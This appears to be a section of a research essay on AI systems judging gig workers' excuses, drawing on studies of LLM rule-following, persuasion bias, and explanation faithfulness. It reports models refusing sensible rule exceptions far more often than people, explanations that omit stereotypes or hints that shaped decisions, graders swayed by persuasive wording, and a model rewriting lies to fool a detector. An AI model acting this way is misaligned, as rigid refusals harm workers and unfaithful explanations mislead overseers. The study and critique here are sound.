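The closest match to the gig-work cases comes from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides whether a driver was at fault when someone cancels a ride. The model receives order data, such as how long the car stood still, and a map that shows the driver's real route over the planned one. In a test on 1,007 difficult cases in which drivers had appealed DiDi's first verdict, the model was right 92% of the time, while no general-purpose model scored above 62%.

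A verdict counted as right if the model agreed with people who applied DiDi's rules, so the test can't show whether the rules are fair to drivers. About 82 of the 1,007 verdicts were wrong by this standard, presumably some in the driver's favour.

An overlapping team got weaker results with a text-based system that writes its own rules from recent decisions. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KDASO*, report that in hard appeals over cancelled rides, 73% of the drivers whom their best version held at fault were actually at fault. For detours, only about 10% of the drivers it marked as acting in bad faith had done so. That figure should worry anyone who wants software to judge motives from a route, since unnecessary detours were also among the fraud signals behind Uber's automatic suspensions. DiDi's staff nevertheless approved 40% of the system's rules and added them to the company's own.

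Records can also be false. Cheng and colleagues describe drivers who use devices to fake their GPS position so that the car appears to have arrived, then blame the passenger for not turning up and collect compensation.

In at least one documented case, an AI agent recommended dismissing a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at the start-up Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker*. The agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco as an Andon Labs experiment. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three "unexcused" late arrivals within 30 days led to a written warning, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), so applying it required judging excuses. But Luna lost track of the policy and let the lateness pass for weeks, until staff told it to search its memory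 for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. That prompt came close to suggesting the answer, so the case is poor evidence of what such an agent would decide by itself.

Other employers mostly use AI to score people rather than to hear them. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed workers in British telecoms and finance call centres, 81% of whom reported constant voice recording, typically with software that estimates the mood of a call. Union representatives told them that the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced in 2025 that it would use AI in its courier complaint channels, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025). This is closer to hearing people's reasons, but the company's aim was to resolve complaints faster, and speed is weak evidence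 of accuracy.

Managers also consult chatbots informally. Six in ten of 1,342 American managers told Resume Builder, a careers website, that they used AI for decisions about the people who report to them, and two-thirds of those had no training in it (The Hill, *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*). Wilkins adds in Futurism that 78% of the managers using AI this way had consulted a chatbot about pay rises. Commercial surveys like this one are weak evidence of exact numbers. An OECD survey found that 67% of American firms and 4% of European ones used software to sanction workers, but most of these tools did simple counting and were not AI, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*.

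### Whether models excuse what people would excuse

Psychologists who study blame ask whether a person intended the harm, could foresee it, had control over it, acted voluntarily and had a duty to act otherwise. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses these factors to test language models, and notes that acting deliberately does not by itself determine whether a person deserves blame. For example, a courier on strike misses a shift deliberately but may not deserve blame for it.

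DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to a missed shift, reported in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They gave 303 people and 13 language models six situations in which a rule stood in the way of a sensible decision, and varied how far each case broke the rule. In one, a shop accepted returned shirts only in their original condition, but the customer had received a torn shirt. Most of the people (73%) would have taken it back, often because the damage was not the customer's fault, while the models refused in the great majority of cases. In another, a friend had asked for flour for a birthday cake and set a limit of $10, but the price was $10.01, and 92% of the people bought it.

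The researchers compared people with models at 60 combinations of situation and severity. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, and less often than Google's, the most flexible group, in 48. Telling models to apply an ethical theory changed little, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training OpenAI's models on just 50 examples in which people explained their decisions worked much better, and the models then made more human-like exceptions even in unrelated situations.

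The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more flexible, though *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) suggests that the next generation is still strict in legal decisions. An earlier study had asked 61 American federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident, when one state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and the other did not. The judges followed the legally correct rule 52% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran don't treat this as clear evidence that the model judges better, because a judge who departs from a rule may be using discretion that the law allows, or pursuing justice.

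A model that follows rules strictly is useful to a platform if the rules include the exceptions. If a company tells such a model never to penalise absence on a union strike day, the model will probably comply. If the company tells it only that a missed shift loses a worker four points, it may work like Deliveroo's old system but send politer messages. *Blind Refusal* (2026) supports this, since it found that models refuse to help people evade even unjust or absurd rules. One of the grounds it lists for breaking a rule is that the rule appears neutral but mostly burdens one group, which is close to the legal definition of indirect discrimination.

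Other evidence is more favourable to the models. People judge whether somebody has broken a rule partly by its wording and partly by its purpose. For example, they may hesitate over whether clean shoes break a ban on shoes meant to keep a flat's floor clean. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' answers to such questions correlated very highly with people's. Models can also be milder than people in assigning blame. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models agreed with people on whether a patient was responsible for harmful behaviour, but were much less likely to say the patient was at fault for not getting a kidney.

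These results seem to conflict, possibly because the models were asked different questions. A model may be strict when asked whether a policy allows an exception but lenient when asked whether the person is to blame. If so, the wording of a platform's prompt could affect a courier's outcome more than the courier's own message.

Models and people can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the person's motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) assess a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Models and people ranked the doctor's character similarly across the four versions of the story. But every model rated the doctor as keener to help others when the doctor reported the fraud, while people's ratings of that motive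 did not change. People also suspected more hostility. A company that checked only whether its model's verdicts matched its staff's would miss these differences, although motive matters a great deal in deciding whether a courier has cheated.

Emotional content can also change the verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing emotions reversed up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. People did not shift in the same systematic way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing anger tends to make models that reason step by step assign more blame and punishment, and it cites older research in which anger had the same effect on people. A furious customer's complaint, placed next to a courier's reply, could therefore influence a human or an automated judge.

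### Wording, length and persuasion

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive phrases to wrong solutions to maths problems and asked 14 models to mark them. All 14 were susceptible and often gave inflated marks. The most robust, GPT-4o, still raised its marks by up to 4.2%. A model can check a maths solution, but it can't check a worker's claim to have had a fever in the same way, so persuasive wording could well have a larger effect on how it judges excuses.

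A plausible explanation can sway a model's judgement even when the writer isn't trying to manipulate it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the question, picture and answer the same and added an ordinary, plausible argument for the answer, which shifted models' judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The paper also lists a preference for longer answers among the biases found in earlier studies. Two couriers whose bike chains broke could therefore get different results if one wrote three fluent paragraphs and the other, writing in a second language, sent "bike broke sorry".

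The evidence on dialect and accent is weaker. Call-centre workers told Pannini and Benassi that they feared losing points for their tone or accent. This shows that they distrust the software, but not that it marks them down for how they speak. A company could check this easily by giving its model the same excuse in several dialects and counting how often it accepts each version.

Details unrelated to the worker can also affect scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that scores shift when the marking criteria are reversed or the marks are relabelled. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested 57 rules and found that models judged a rule broken less often when the prompt contained all the rules than when it contained only that one. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar at DiDi, where a model overlooked a larger share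 of the rules as the list grew. Adding a paragraph about helmets might therefore change who loses points for a missed shift. A courier could benefit if the model overlooks the rule on lateness, or be harmed if it overlooks the exception for strikes.

Lies are the hardest problem for evaluators that read a person's reasons. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) found that a language model could rewrite false statements so that an automated lie detector classified them as true in 90.6% of cases, and that it did this better than people. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested four fairly small models on spotting lies in text and found that they tended to judge statements to be true, and that the larger ones were not much more accurate. This tendency helps honest couriers, but it also means that any courier with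 a chatbot can probably produce an acceptable excuse in a few seconds.

### Whether the explanation matches the decision

A model can write an explanation for every decision, which no platform in the court cases offered. The Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied", so it matters whether the model's explanation is true.

A model's explanation of its decision is often incomplete. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of a model that compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and favoured the woman by 74% to 26%. If age or sex influenced that figure and the explanation mentions only the applicants' personalities, it leaves out what the unsuccessful applicant most needs to know. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier experiments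 in which models that relied on a stereotype frequently justified their answer without mentioning it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which more advanced reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them. Asking for an explanation may even change the decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

The explanations still have some value, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a second model could predict the first one's decisions better after receiving its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So a courier who reads such an explanation probably learns something true about how the system decides, but would be unwise to assume that the explanation is complete.

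*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that even a true explanation can fail to help. Suppose a platform blocks Marta because her licence has expired and she has missed three shifts, and either reason alone would be enough. A message that mentions only the licence is accurate, but Marta will still be blocked after she renews it.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by not relying on the model's own explanation. If the model only classifies a courier's message as "illness", "strike" or "other", and ordinary software then applies a written rule, the company can easily explain the second step exactly. The model may still mislabel the message, but the courier can see the label and object.

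### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive both rely on a human reviewer as the main safeguard, but experiments give limited grounds for confidence in human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises three older studies. Green and Chen (2019) had people decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the number. In a 1999 study, flight crews cross-checked less when an automated system gave recommendations, and they followed some recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

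Reviewers do not always defer to software. Some people trust an algorithm less than they should once they have seen it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms the human alternative, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which studies college admissions. Judging applicants is like judging excuses in that there is often no single correct answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. The paper therefore examines whether reviewers would decide differently about the same person if the software had given a different score. A platform could test this by showing some staff a courier's file with the recommendation "reject" and others the same file with "accept". If the staff nearly always follow the recommendation, their review is not much more than the symbolic act that the Amsterdam appeal court found at Uber.

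*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most of these experiments for using artificial tasks. They therefore don't show how well a trained team with access to location data and a telephone would do, and such a team might do considerably better. From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and will require a human to verify the decision independently with information from outside the system (Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026)). This requirement is more specific than the European rules. A reviewer could probably comply by phoning the courier, but not by only rereading the model's summary.

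### A thousand missed shifts under three designs

Suppose couriers on a platform miss 1,000 shifts in a month, 200 of them for a protected reason such as a strike or a disability, and the couriers claim a protected reason for every absence. A blind rule that penalises every absence would penalise all 200 protected ones. A model that assesses each claim, rejecting 10% of true claims and accepting 20% of false ones, would penalise 20 protected absences and excuse 160 unprotected ones. Dropping the penalty would excuse all 200 protected absences and all 800 unprotected ones.

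| Design | Penalised despite a protected reason | Others penalised | Others not penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind rule | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Model assesses claims | 20 | 640 | 160 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 800 |

The model spares 180 of the 200 couriers whom the law protects, which is a large improvement on the blind rule, but it also excuses 160 others on the basis of false claims. Some of those 160 may have done nothing wrong beyond making the false claim, since they may have had ordinary flu or a burst pipe.

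Assuming that everyone makes a claim makes the model look better than it would be in practice. If 50 of the 200 say nothing, perhaps because they don't want the company to know about a strike or an illness, the platform penalises all 50. It also penalises 15 of the 150 who do claim, for a total of 65. Silence then leads to more than three times as many penalties as the model's errors. A better model would not prevent the penalties for silence, and the Palermo judge's view that a company may not make strikers announce themselves suggests that courts might not accept them.

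False claims could also become much more convincing. If couriers had chatbots write their excuses and the model accepted 90% of the false ones, roughly the rate at which rewritten lies got past the detector, it would excuse 720 of the 800. This elaborate system would hardly deter anyone, and of the 100 couriers who still lost points, 20 would be punished wrongly because they had a protected reason.

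Human review of the rejected claims would help, but it is tedious. The model in the table rejects 660 claims, of which 20 are true, so a reviewer would find one honest courier in every 33 files. A reviewer who always agreed with the model would be right 97% of the time but would help none of those 20 couriers. At ten minutes a file, the review would take 110 hours, only a third less than the 167 hours needed to hear all 1,000 couriers without a model.

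Dropping the penalty removes these errors and also the incentive to turn up. We can't tell from this example how many more shifts couriers would miss, and that determines whether the design is affordable. Chinese delivery platforms are trying a partial version for late deliveries. Sixth Tone reports that JD.com began a pilot in 25 cities in October 2025 that replaced fines with deductions from a courier's service score. Meituan had started a similar scheme in one city in December 2024 and expanded it to 22 by August 2025. Couriers no longer lose money immediately, but the deduction still depends on how late they were, and apparently not on why. Whether this is much of an improvement depends on how the score affects their later work.

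### The case for blind rules

Blind rules are more defensible than the Bologna ruling might suggest, because they are consistent. A percentage gives the same result every day, whoever writes the prompt and however long the rulebook is. Luna excused lateness for weeks because it had lost its own policy, which could not happen with a simple count. Human discretion is not obviously better, since the federal judges followed the applicable law in about half of the cases.

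Blind rules are also less intrusive. Nobody has to tell a company about depression, a miscarriage or a union meeting, and the company has no file of such things to lose or misuse. EU law limits the collection of this kind of data out of the same concern. A blind rule also leaves little room for favouritism. A dispatcher who judges excuses can favour his friends, and a model can favour people who write well, which is harder to notice.

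The strongest point, at least for couriers, is about invented excuses. If one courier admits that he overslept and another, who also overslept, reports a stomach bug, the blind rule takes points from both. A model that reads their reasons always takes points from the honest courier but may excuse the one who lied. This penalises honesty and, over time, teaches people to lie.

These arguments work well where the penalty is small and couriers can recover from it quickly. They are much weaker when a score determines whether someone can pay the rent, and they fail when the law protects the person's reason for being absent. Even Deliveroo made two exceptions to its rule. The privacy argument supports dropping the penalty, or ignoring everyone's first few absences, at least as well as it supports penalising everybody.

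### Who should bear the remaining errors

Any design that keeps a penalty will make mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects a claim, the courier loses access to work, whereas if it wrongly accepts one, the platform's loss is a gap on Saturday evening that it has already had to deal with. The courier's loss usually hurts more, because it falls on one person with little to spare, while the platform can spread its loss over thousands of orders. This favours accepting a claim unless the records contradict it.

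The platform also chooses the balance between rejecting true claims and accepting false ones. A stricter setting might reject 30% of true claims and accept 5% of false ones, which in the example would penalise 60 couriers with a protected reason and excuse 40 without one. A company that loses money through absences has an incentive to make the setting stricter, and couriers would not see the change because they see only their own results. It would make sense to give both error rates to the works council or the regulator, which could check them by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims.

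An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the 200 couriers with a protected reason write in a second language, and the model rejects 30% of their claims but only 5% of the other 160. It then penalises 12 couriers in the first group and 8 in the second. The overall error rate is still 10%, but couriers in the first group are six times as likely to be wrongly penalised. If this difference followed ethnic origin, a system meant to cure indirect discrimination would have introduced a new kind.

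Leniency also harms other workers when scores are relative. A rider who kept a place in Deliveroo's first band through a false excuse would have pushed out someone who had turned up, so a colleague would bear the loss rather than the company. Platforms could prevent this by using a fixed threshold, such as 90% attendance, and opening enough early places for everyone who reaches it. They would lose some control over who works when, which seems fair because they chose to impose the penalty.
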